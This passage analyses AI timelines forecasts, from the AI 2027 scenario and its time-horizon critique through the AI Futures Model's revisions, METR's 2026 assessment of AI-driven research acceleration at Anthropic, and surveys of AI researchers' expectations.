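The series began with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over coding at a leading company in early 2027 and far surpasses humans at all cognitive work about a year later. In AXRP's *50* (2026), an AI safety podcast episode, Eli Lifland explains that 2027 was close to Daniel Kokotajlo's median when the two began writing. His median had moved later by the time they published, but shifting the whole story by a year would have taken a lot of work. The team still considered 2027 one of the most likely years, so the title refers to a year near the peak of their probability distributions rather than the median.

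Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) published the model behind the date in *Timelines Forecast*. They used two methods to forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. This milestone is slightly more demanding than the Automated Coder (AC).

The time-horizon method extends a trend found by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. In early 2025, the best model succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take people 15 minutes. The forecasters estimated how quickly this task length was doubling and guessed how long it must become. They then added time for the AI to become cheap and fast enough, and shortened the result to allow for AI speeding up its own development.

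The second method, "benchmarks and gaps", starts from the date when AI would match the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of engineering tasks from AI research. It then adds some months for each remaining gap between those tasks and real work, such as handling very large codebases or working without feedback. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, applied this method with its own estimates. The table gives medians, with 80% ranges in brackets:

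| | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | 2027 (2025–2039) | 2027 (2025–2033) | – |
| Benchmarks and gaps | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025–2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| Adjusted for other factors | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026–2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

All of them ended up with later dates than their models gave. *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast* points out that it is hard to consider every factor when forecasting within a model.

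### The shape of the curve

In June 2025 titotal, a computational physicist and blogger, argued in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* that the result came mostly from the assumed shape of the time-horizon curve. Lifland had assigned a 45% probability to exponential growth, in which every doubling takes equally long, and 45% to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. He gave the other 10% to a curve on which doublings get slower.

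With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the superexponential curve completes infinitely many doublings in a finite time:

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

The time horizon therefore becomes infinite around the end of 2028, whatever its starting value. A Reddit user tried a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. The simulation's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

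A calculation from the central estimates shows how much depends on the shape. Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need a time horizon of 1.5 months, and Lifland thought it would need 10 years. Counting 2,000 working hours to the year, and leaving out the later adjustments, the wait from March 2025 would be:

| Shape of the trend | 1.5-month horizon | 10-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 10% faster | 29 months | 37 months |
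| Constant doubling time | 45 months | 73 months |
| Each doubling 10% slower | 71 months | 168 months |

The two requirements differ by a factor of 80, but on the superexponential curve, switching between them moves the date by only eight months. With Lifland's requirement, switching between the two curve shapes he thought equally likely moves the date by three years.

The data did not show which curve shape was right. titotal fitted two different faster-than-exponential curves, each with three parameters, to METR's 11 data points, and they matched the data about equally well. By 2030, one curve reached an infinite time horizon and the other reached a time horizon of a few months. titotal then drew six defensible fits to the data, which put the arrival of the superhuman coder anywhere from less than a year away to never.

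titotal also found that part of the second method's evidence never entered the simulation. Lifland and Jurkovic had fitted a curve to RE-Bench scores, which suggested that AI would reach the required score in 2026. The code ignored this curve and used ranges that the forecasters had chosen themselves, which in Lifland's case ran from September 2025 to January 2031. Lifland told titotal that the fitted curve had "informed" these ranges.

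The AI 2027 forecasters rejected most of the critique in a reply later that year, but paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. One was a coding error that exaggerated how much AI would speed up research before it could fully automate coding. Lifland and Jurkovic put the effect at about nine months. After the group made corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, and a few of its own, Lifland's median under the time-horizon method moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

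They agreed that many curves fit the data, but thought they should have given the superexponential curve more weight. An AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length has no finite time horizon, so the trend must eventually grow faster than an exponential. They also objected to the nanosecond test because an AI with such a short time horizon would be at an earlier and slower point on the curve, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time.

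This is a fair answer to the nanosecond test. The argument about infinite time horizons is less useful for forecasting dates, because it implies that the curve bends upwards but not where it does. Lifland guessed that the bend would become substantial at tasks lasting weeks to months, and he thought the formula was too aggressive at shorter lengths.

### A single model in three stages

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), released in December, replaced both methods with one simulation. The first stage uses the time-horizon trend to estimate how much effective compute AC requires, then calculates when a leading company will have that much, allowing for slower growth in chips and staff and for AI's help with research. The second stage runs from AC to the Superhuman AI Researcher, which also matches the best human researcher's "research taste", or skill at choosing experiments and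 learning from them. In the third stage, AI improves itself until it is far better than people at virtually all cognitive tasks.

With Lifland's median values, the new model put the superhuman coder in December 2031, about five years later than the superexponential version of the old time-horizon method. The group attributes the shift to these changes:

| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| Less help from AI before it fully automates coding | about 2 years |
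| Counting the computation that experiments need | about 1 year |
| Slower projected growth in computation and staff | about 1 year |
| New parameter estimates, mostly for the time-horizon trend | about 1 year |

The first two changes are mainly structural, and they account for three of the five years. The group says better modelling changed its views more than new data did. Lifland's original range for the time-horizon method, 2025 to 2039, did include the new date.

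The shape of the time-horizon trend was still the weak point. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa objects that the AI Futures Model has 33 parameters and that one of them could move AC from 2028 to 2049. That parameter controls how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon is than the last. With Kokotajlo's other inputs, switching to a plain exponential delayed AC by five years, to 2034, but a faster doubling time from recent data brought it back to 2030. Because the model represents the form of the trend as a number, forecasters' disagreement about that form looks like parameter uncertainty.

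The next revision, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), kept the model's structure but changed its inputs. Kokotajlo's median for AC moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both assumed faster doubling because of new test results. Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon he thought AC would need from three years to one, because a new Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. At his new doubling time of four months, that cut alone brings his forecast forward by about six months.

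### Three ways to date the Automated Coder

By August the group no longer wanted to depend on time horizons alone. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two other ways of estimating the effective compute that AC requires, one using coding uplift and the other using revenue.

For revenue, the forecasters relate the leading AI developer's annualised revenue to a combined score across many AI benchmarks. Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on that score. They extend this relationship to guess the company's revenue when AC arrives. Revenue also depends on things other than AI ability, such as the share of computing power a company devotes to customers, and the forecasters use their judgement to allow for these.

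They prefer coding uplift because they find it easier to estimate the uplift AC would bring than the time horizon or revenue that would correspond to it. Uplift minus one also seems to grow more nearly exponentially with capability than time horizon does. However, time horizon is easier to measure. Each forecaster runs the model with each of the three methods and weights the results, which the model combines into a mixture.

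The group's simple uplift model comes down to one formula:

months to AC = doubling time × log₂[(uplift at AC − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1)]

Kokotajlo's medians (2x now, 20x at AC and a five-month doubling time) put AC about 21 months after mid-August 2026, in May 2028.

The evidence for today's uplift conflicts. Anthropic employees surveyed in April gave an average of 4x. A METR study found between 1.04x and 1.2x, though METR thinks this is too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic's surveys had risen from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, which implies a doubling time of about two months, or about 3.5 after a correction for an unusually strong new model. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly in deference to Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt. Changing one input at a time gives:

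| Input changed | Months to AC | Arrival |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift now: 4x | 13 | September 2027 |
| Uplift now: 1.04x | 44 | April 2030 |
| Doubling time: 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Uplift at AC: 32x | 25 | September 2028 |

The last row uses the full model's median, which Kokotajlo considers a little too high. Uncertainty about what AC will look like matters less here than uncertainty about how useful AI is now, which better studies of programmers could reduce. In the full model, the doubling time also shortens as AC approaches. That probably helps explain why the model's combined median for Kokotajlo was around December 2027, five months earlier than the simple calculation gives.

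### Three forecasters, three curves

The group published a separate final forecast for each author, conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible. It revised all three in November, in Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). These are the August dates for AC:

| | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
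| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The 10th percentiles are within five months of each other, while the 90th percentiles are up to 40 years apart. All three forecasters thought AC might come very soon, but they disagreed much more about how long it could take otherwise. Comparing only the medians would hide this difference. The gap between Lifland's and Kokotajlo's medians has also stayed about the same size while the forecast dates have gotten nearer, which Lifland calls "somewhat concerning".

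These are all-things-considered forecasts, in which each author adjusts the model's output by judgement. Brendan Halstead thought a 70% chance of AC by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035 were too confident, and cut them to 60% and 80%. Halstead did this partly to allow for unknown problems and partly because poor reasoning about evidence, or failure to do what people intend, might hold AI back.

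The cut amounts to giving some weight to a case outside the model. If AC could not arrive by 2030 in that case, a weight of one in seven would lower 70% to 60%. For 2035, a weight of about one in nine would lower 90% to 80%. Both weights are close to the 10% that Cotra set aside for "none of these". AR5 also allowed for errors its models shared, though its discount did not favour either direction and Halstead's favours later dates.

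Lifland also moved the dates later, because the model might contain mistakes and a shortage of training data might slow progress. He had done the same in April 2025, when the earlier model's median was December 2028 and his own was 2030, and he believes 2030 now looks more accurate. This is weak support for the adjustment, since no superhuman coder existed yet and he was judging an old forecast by his newer opinions. He made a smaller adjustment this time because the group had tested the new model more thoroughly.

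Kokotajlo, by contrast, narrowed the model's distribution slightly because the three methods agreed, and moved it one month earlier because of a comparison with *AI 2027*. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) had found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. At 75%, AC would arrive in mid-2027. This assumes that progress will stay at 75% of the scenario's pace, even though the group expects growth in computation and staff to slow.

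### How much the agreement is worth

All three methods gave similar dates with Kokotajlo's inputs. Lifland and colleagues call this surprising and "somewhat encouraging", and Kokotajlo describes the answers as independent.

The methods do use different measurements. METR times people on set tasks, companies ask programmers how much faster they work, and revenue comes from company finances. A badly designed METR task would not affect revenue. Kokotajlo also says he guessed the parameters before calculating the dates, so the results could have disagreed.

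But each method estimates only how much effective compute AC requires, and the same simulation then turns that estimate into a date. If the simulation overestimates growth in chip supply, all three dates will be too early. The measurements also respond to the same events. A good year for coding agents lengthens time horizons, speeds up programmers and brings in revenue, so all three trends steepen together even if the improvement is temporary.

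The same people also chose the inputs for every method. For time horizon and revenue, they had to guess what level would match AC, which nobody has observed yet. The authors acknowledge that they may have unconsciously picked values that confirmed their existing views, though they tried not to look at the results first. Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before he set his own uplift parameters.

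The 2025 forecasts show how this kind of agreement can mislead. Lifland's two original methods gave medians of 2027 and 2028, and his revisions in May pushed both back by two years, to 2029 and 2030, leaving them still a year apart. Both methods also relied on the same calculation of AI's contribution to research, in which the group later fixed the coding error. Changing the forecaster made more difference than changing the method, as three sets of estimates for the benchmarks-and-gaps method gave medians of 2027, 2028 and 2032.

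A better test would assign each method to a separate team that had not seen the others' dates. Kwa's model, from METR, provides a partial check. It has eight parameters, uses no time horizons and gives a median of 2032 for the automation of 99% of AI research and development. However, Kwa wrote it as a simplification of the AI Futures Model and took parameter values partly from other timeline models and from asking around. It also uses deliberately conservative assumptions and a different milestone. The model supports the same broad conclusion without the disputed time-horizon curve, but it is not an independent estimate of the date.

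The three methods give similar central dates, so disagreement between them adds little to the width of Kokotajlo's combined curve. Most of the width must come from uncertainty within each method, including uncertainty about the shape of the time-horizon trend. Splitting the variance by method would therefore show little structural disagreement, even though forecasters strongly disagree about that shape.

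### The interactive site and the headline chart

On the group's interactive site, anyone can run the model with each of the three methods, change the parameters and replace the superexponential time-horizon trend with an exponential one. The site also shows each author's adjusted forecast. With some effort, a reader can work out how much a forecast date depends on the method and how much on the forecaster.

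The headline chart shows a separate curve for each author instead of averaging them, so readers can see how much the authors disagree. It does not separate the three methods or show their weights, and each curve includes the author's adjustments. Lifland's 90th percentile, for example, is in 2070, but readers cannot tell from the chart how much of that long tail came from the model and how much he added because he thought the model might be wrong.

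## November 2026: evidence the AI Futures Model had judged improbable

Less than three months after their August forecasts, the AI Futures Project's forecasters had to explain a result that their model had treated as very unlikely. METR, which measures time horizons, had spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping with the research.

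### What METR measured

A METR team equivalent to two and a half full-time employees worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. The team held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, headcount and AI use. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR runs on donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models.

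The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other defensible ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from every developer lowered the estimate to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

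METR concluded that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks was probably about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, but thought factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers described "signs of life".

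The rise may also include a one-time step. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the scores of Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single step up when the company introduced its Mythos models. The scores of unreleased models make that hard to believe. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, found that a step followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate fits the data quite well. A forecaster who extrapolates the whole rise as a trend assumes that the step will keep repeating.

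### The evidence Anthropic withheld

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. The redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, and METR had not yet reached any conclusion on that question.

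METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on them. It also acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. But the public cannot check the 80% guess. An IPCC author team would have to publish a traceable account of how it reached such a finding, whereas Anthropic, the company being assessed, controlled how much of its reasoning METR could publish.

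The public version of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August had already omitted uncertainty stated in the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. The public version said AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

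### Why this tested the model

Nobody can check a forecast of an arrival date until the milestone arrives or the date passes. But the AI Futures Model simulates the whole path to each milestone, including how much AI speeds up progress. The August version therefore implied a probability distribution for the speedup in November 2026.

Lifland and colleagues read METR's findings as a 1.7x speedup due to AI. Taking 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale gives nearly the same figure, since 2^0.8 is about 1.74. The same calculation shows how much the result depends on METR's two judgements:

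| Total pace | If AI explains 50% | If AI explains 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 1.14x | 1.23x |
| 2x | 1.41x | 1.74x |
| 3x | 1.73x | 2.41x |

Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive of the group's three sets, the August model gave less than a 4% chance of a speedup of 1.7x or more by November. If METR's central estimates are right, this result is strong evidence against the model. But METR's range also allows a true speedup nearer 1.2x, in which case there may be little discrepancy to explain.

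Ryan Greenblatt, whose views had influenced Kokotajlo's August inputs, was also surprised. He had expected a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026. Mowshowitz was less sympathetic to the surprise, because six weeks earlier Anthropic had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5x in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5.

### New dates from old and new methods

The forecasters concentrated on the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), meaning AI that a company would rely on alone in preference to the world's best human researchers working without AI. They estimated its arrival with several simple calculations and with a filtered version of their existing model:

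| Method | Arrival of SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' self-reported uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much research work AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the benchmark index | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model of AI improving itself | Some time in 2027 |
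| AI Futures Model, filtered to match a 1.7x speedup | February 2027 |

The agreement is weaker than the number of rows suggests. The research-taste calculation is a simplified version of the AI Futures Model, and most of the others rely on Anthropic's data. Davidson's model gives its date only if AI can keep accelerating its own progress through better software alone, which is one of the main points in dispute. However, the extrapolations of research taste, self-reported uplift and automation leave out further speedup from automation, and that speedup would make SAR arrive earlier.

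After weighing these results, all the forecasters thought SAR would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. In August, Kokotajlo had given only a 50% chance of SAR before 2029. The group also gave a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, would arrive before 2028. The METR report influenced them more than any other piece of evidence.

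The reaction in *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) is a little cooler. Mowshowitz puts the probability of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people now treat superintelligence that year as the baseline.

### Why filtering cannot repair a model

To filter the model, the forecasters kept its equations and parameter ranges but retained only the simulations that matched METR's estimate. In the notation used earlier, with θ for parameters and S for structure, they calculated

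P(θ | evidence, S) ∝ P(evidence | θ, S) × P(θ | S)

Every term is conditional on the structure S, so the evidence can only change how believable different sets of parameter values are relative to one another. It cannot make S itself less believable, however badly S predicted the evidence.

With Kokotajlo's inputs, fewer than 4% of the August simulations would have reached a 1.7x speedup by November. Keeping only those runs bases the new forecast on a small group with unusual parameter values. In the median remaining run, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding that AI could contribute little to the most important parts of training without human help, though a median researcher may not contribute much to those parts either.

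If Anthropic sped up because of something the equations omit, the filter would select the parameter values that best reproduce its effect. Those values could fit the November evidence well and still give the wrong forecast for 2027. The climate researchers Cael and colleagues faced a similar risk when they weighted simulations by their fit to the temperature record, but they used six equations, so the record could at least shift weight from one equation to another.

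Suppose that in August a forecaster put 90% weight on the AI Futures Model and 10% on a rival model. If the AI Futures Model implied a 4% chance of a 1.7x speedup by November and the rival implied 40%, observing that speedup would raise the rival's weight to about 53%. The combined forecast would then depend mainly on the date the rival implied, which could be earlier or later than February 2027.

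The filter's results also depend on which evidence it uses. When the forecasters required a 1.2x speedup in May 2026 as well as 1.7x in November, the SAR forecast moved later. Runs that met only the November condition had typically been growing faster, so they reached SAR sooner.

Lifland and colleagues looked for structural mistakes as well as bad parameter values. They called the analysis highly preliminary, reached no strong conclusions, and published quickly because they considered the subject urgent. The simple extrapolations partly compensate, because some do not use the model's equations, but they do not show why the model failed.

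### Is AI labour enough to explain the speedup?

A 1.7x speedup in overall progress requires researchers to work much more than 1.7 times as fast. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains why in three steps. Cotra now works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

Overall capability depends on training computation and better algorithms. If training computation keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times because the size and causes of the speedup are uncertain. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, progress in algorithms is proportional to the square root of labour, so labour must speed up 4 to 9 times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the required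 labour speedup to perhaps 10 times.

Anthropic staff had informally reported an uplift of about 12x, which Cotra found surprisingly consistent with this estimate. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, draws the opposite conclusion from similar arithmetic. Tadepalli had first accepted METR's account and shown that a 7x uplift could produce a 1.6x overall speedup, but later decided that 7x was not believable. The calculation uses Greenblatt's formula:

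software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experimental computing^0.45

Under this formula, losing a 7x uplift would do as much damage as cutting experimental computing by a factor of 7^(0.55/0.45), or about 11. Anthropic should therefore prefer losing 91% of its experimental computing to losing its best AI. By a related calculation, it should also prefer dismissing 98% of its researchers to losing that AI. Tadepalli doubts that Anthropic's researchers would agree to either trade.

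OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question. The median respondent would give up 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, to use the latest AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. Tadepalli converts both answers into an uplift of about 1.3x, which would speed up overall progress by only 10 to 12%. This estimate probably understates AI's contribution, because it leaves out the help GPT-5.2 already gave, and OpenAI's researchers may use AI differently from Anthropic's. Tadepalli also expects the true uplift to be higher.

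But the 12x figure is weak evidence as well. It came from Slack polls that staff answered with emoji, and METR treated it as very loose. In a May survey by METR (2026), respondents reported a median 3x increase in speed but only a 1.4x to 2x increase in the value of their work. Lifland and colleagues accept that self-reports may be too optimistic. Their extrapolation of those reports gives the latest date in the table, so dropping it would not make their forecast later.

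Tadepalli's other explanation is more computing power for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but experimental compute could still have grown faster. If it grew at twice its usual rate, Greenblatt's model would give a 1.24x speedup with no extra help from AI. Anthropic also had a good reason to expand experimental compute, because more productive researchers have more ideas to test.

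Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, estimates that allowing for this would cut AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. A rough calculation gives a similar answer. If experimental computing rose in proportion to uplift, labour would account for 55% of the combined effect of labour and computing on a logarithmic scale. Applying that share to METR's 80% gives 44%, or a speedup of about 1.36x (2^0.44) instead of 1.7x.

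Anthropic would have added the extra computing because AI made researchers more productive, so one could reasonably credit AI with it too. But the distinction matters for a forecast, because a shortage of chips could slow the speedup if chips caused much of it. A company can give every researcher a better model in a day, but to run more experiments it must buy more chips or take them from other work.

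Tadepalli also cites Google DeepMind. Its new models have caught up on public benchmarks, even though its results on automating research look closer to OpenAI's than to what METR describes at Anthropic. If help from internal AI were decisive, DeepMind should have fallen further behind. This evidence is suggestive at best, because Anthropic and OpenAI may still have much better models that they have not released.

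### From AI researcher to top expert in everything

METR studied how AI helps Anthropic build better AI, not whether automating that work would soon produce AI that matches top lawyers, biologists or managers. In the AI Futures Model, TED-AI is a further milestone of AI research, so faster research brings it closer. As Tadepalli points out, many people with long timelines reject this assumption because they expect progress to depend on collecting data in fields outside AI research.

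The forecast for TED-AI can be split accordingly:

P(TED-AI before 2028) = P(SAR early enough) × P(TED-AI follows before 2028 | SAR early enough)

The formula assumes that SAR comes first. Suppose two forecasters read METR's report and both give the first factor 60%. One gives the second factor 80% and gets a 48% chance of TED-AI before 2028, while the other gives it 20% and gets 12%. METR's evidence bears only on the first factor, so it gives neither forecaster a reason to adopt the other's view of the second. The published 35–65% range does not show how much of the remaining doubt concerns each factor.

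Data from other companies gives the sceptics some support. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of tasks that AI completes on benchmarks with the length of research tasks it completes inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, estimates based on METR's benchmark trend were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Progress on well-specified tasks may therefore be a poor guide to progress on messier work, even within AI research. However, Naam did not include Anthropic's internal figures, and a superhuman researcher might still close a large gap quickly.

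Kokotajlo answered this kind of objection in a discussion with Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). He expects that once AI has fully automated AI research, faster progress will soon remove current weaknesses, such as the need for so much training data, and produce AI that could learn flexibly from all sorts of experience. The reply is coherent, but it predicts what a superhuman researcher would achieve, and none exists to observe.

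### Erdil's slower forecast

Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040.

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about a "software-only singularity". In this scenario, AI finds more efficient ways to use a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed amount of non-synthetic data, which produces better AI that finds further improvements. An explosion requires this cycle to continue through many orders of magnitude before it runs out, perhaps fitting ten years of progress into six months. Erdil thinks the evidence is too thin to give this a high probability. Kokotajlo is somewhat uncertain how much progress would accelerate, but thinks a large acceleration is more likely than not.

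Their forecasts make their beliefs look further apart than they are. If an intelligence explosion also counts as full automation, Erdil gives full automation a 20% chance of arriving before 2029 and a further 30% chance of arriving between then and 2040. Raising that 20% to 50% would move the median from 2040 to the end of 2028, even if Erdil's forecast for AI development without an explosion stayed the same. Patel reports that both men consider the difference in probability fairly small and agree that society needs a workable plan in either case.

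### Which disputes are about structure

More data on the present could settle several of these disputes without changing anyone's model. The rest are structural:

| Question | Type | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster is Anthropic's progress? | Parameter | Scores on harder benchmarks |
| How much does AI speed up researchers? | Parameter | Controlled trials instead of self-reports |
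| How fast did experimental computing grow? | Parameter | Anthropic's computing records |
| Does a company expand experiments when AI makes researchers more productive? | Structure | The same records over several model releases |
| Did the index jump once, or is it on a faster trend? | Structure | Scores of the next few models |
| Does progress on well-specified tasks carry over to messy work? | Structure | Success rates on real projects |
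| Can better software alone sustain an explosion? | Structure | Progress while computing power stays fixed |
| Does SAR quickly lead to TED-AI? | Structure | Gains in fields where data is slow to collect |

Answering the parameter questions depends largely on records and experiments that AI companies control. Some of the structural questions may get decisive evidence only during the events that the forecasts are meant to warn about. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence by the end of 2027, while Erdil expects that AI will by then be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and direct robots to fold laundry at roughly human speed.

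## Expert surveys: averaging respondents who hold different models

Kokotajlo and Erdil could trace most of their disagreement to one question, whether better software alone can sustain an intelligence explosion. Surveys reach far more people but mostly collect dates and probabilities, so the results seldom show why respondents' forecasts differ.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey of AI researchers. The 2,778 respondents, about 15% of those contacted, had recently published at six leading AI venues. A journal version followed in October 2025, but the answers date from autumn 2023.

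### From three answers to one curve

Each respondent supplied three points on a cumulative probability curve. Half received fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and gave the number of years until each would be reached. The other half received fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years away, and gave a probability for each. Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution, a smooth curve with two adjustable numbers, to each person's three points, then averaged the heights of the curves at each date. The result is an equal-weight mixture with respondents in place of models. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the report on the first survey in the series, also calls it a mixture.

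A gamma distribution often cannot pass through all three points. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found a respondent who gave a 90% chance within 150 years but whose fitted curve gave 99.98%. Such errors barely affect the average. The larger problem is that a casual reader could easily mistake the narrow band around the average curve in the published chart for the range of opinion, when it shows how precisely the sample measures the average view. A band wide enough to hold 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the whole chart.

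### Two questions, 69 years apart

The survey asked about human-level AI in two ways. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) means machines can do every task without human help "better and more cheaply than human workers". Full automation of labour means that it would be possible, for every occupation, to build machines that outperform people at a lower cost. Both definitions exclude work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service, and for both the survey told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption".

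| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 50% date in the 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 |
| Full automation of labour | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 |

Machines that can do every task can presumably do every job, so full automation should not come decades later. Because different random groups answered the two questions, the gap does not prove that any one researcher was inconsistent. But random groups of this size should hold similar beliefs on average, so the gap must come mostly from the questions.

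Respondents may have separated capability from adoption. Sarma and colleagues read the results this way, describing full automation as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. Respondents were told to disregard adoption, though Grace and colleagues accept that some may have ignored the instruction. They also note that only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The full-automation question came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and picturing particular jobs may have made automation seem harder.

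Adoption cannot explain the other large effect of wording. Respondents who named dates put the 50% point for HLMI 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away. In the raw answers, the median date for a 50% chance of HLMI was 20 years away, but the median probability of HLMI within 20 years was only 30%. A researcher with a definite model of AI progress should give roughly consistent answers to both questions, so many respondents probably had no model detailed enough to produce a date.

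Even so, the 69-year gap is more than noise. The 2016 survey had a similar gap, with even odds of HLMI in 45 years and of full automation in 122, and so did the 2022 survey. Something about the questions consistently produces later dates for full automation. The distinction between capability and adoption could explain part of the gap, but the survey cannot show how much, because it had no direct question about adoption. Adamczewski mentions the view that expert opinion on these dates is "undefined or unstable", but still prefers to combine the two questions, because readers will otherwise pick one. Of seven articles that cited either date, six gave only the earlier one.

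Averaging also hides a split over full automation. For 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one large cluster of individual curves near 0% and another near 100%. The average passes 50% early in the next century, a forecast few respondents in either cluster would share, and does not reach 80% until 2843. Some of the split may come from pooling answers to differently worded questions.

Adamczewski's alternative combines both milestones, uses the median curve and reports the range of the middle half of responses. It gives a 20% chance by 2048, but a quarter of respondents put the chance below 1% and another quarter put it above 60%. Including those two figures barely lengthens a summary, and readers can see from them that the 20% is not a consensus.

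### The expert panel and the Millennium Prize question

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel collects experts' reasons as well as their numerical forecasts. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe its first three monthly surveys, which began in June 2025 with 339 experts from universities, industry and policy. On questions that asked for a range, they attribute 49% of the total variation to uncertainty within each expert's forecast and 51% to disagreement between experts.

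The 49% and the 51% can each include both parameter and structural uncertainty. One expert attributed a wide forecast to "the ambivalence I feel between competing narratives", which is structural uncertainty within one person. Two experts can also share a model and disagree about a growth rate. An expert's profession doesn't identify their model either. Murphy and colleagues compared computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists in 408 pairings and found significant differences in 7.8% of them, when chance alone would produce about 5%.

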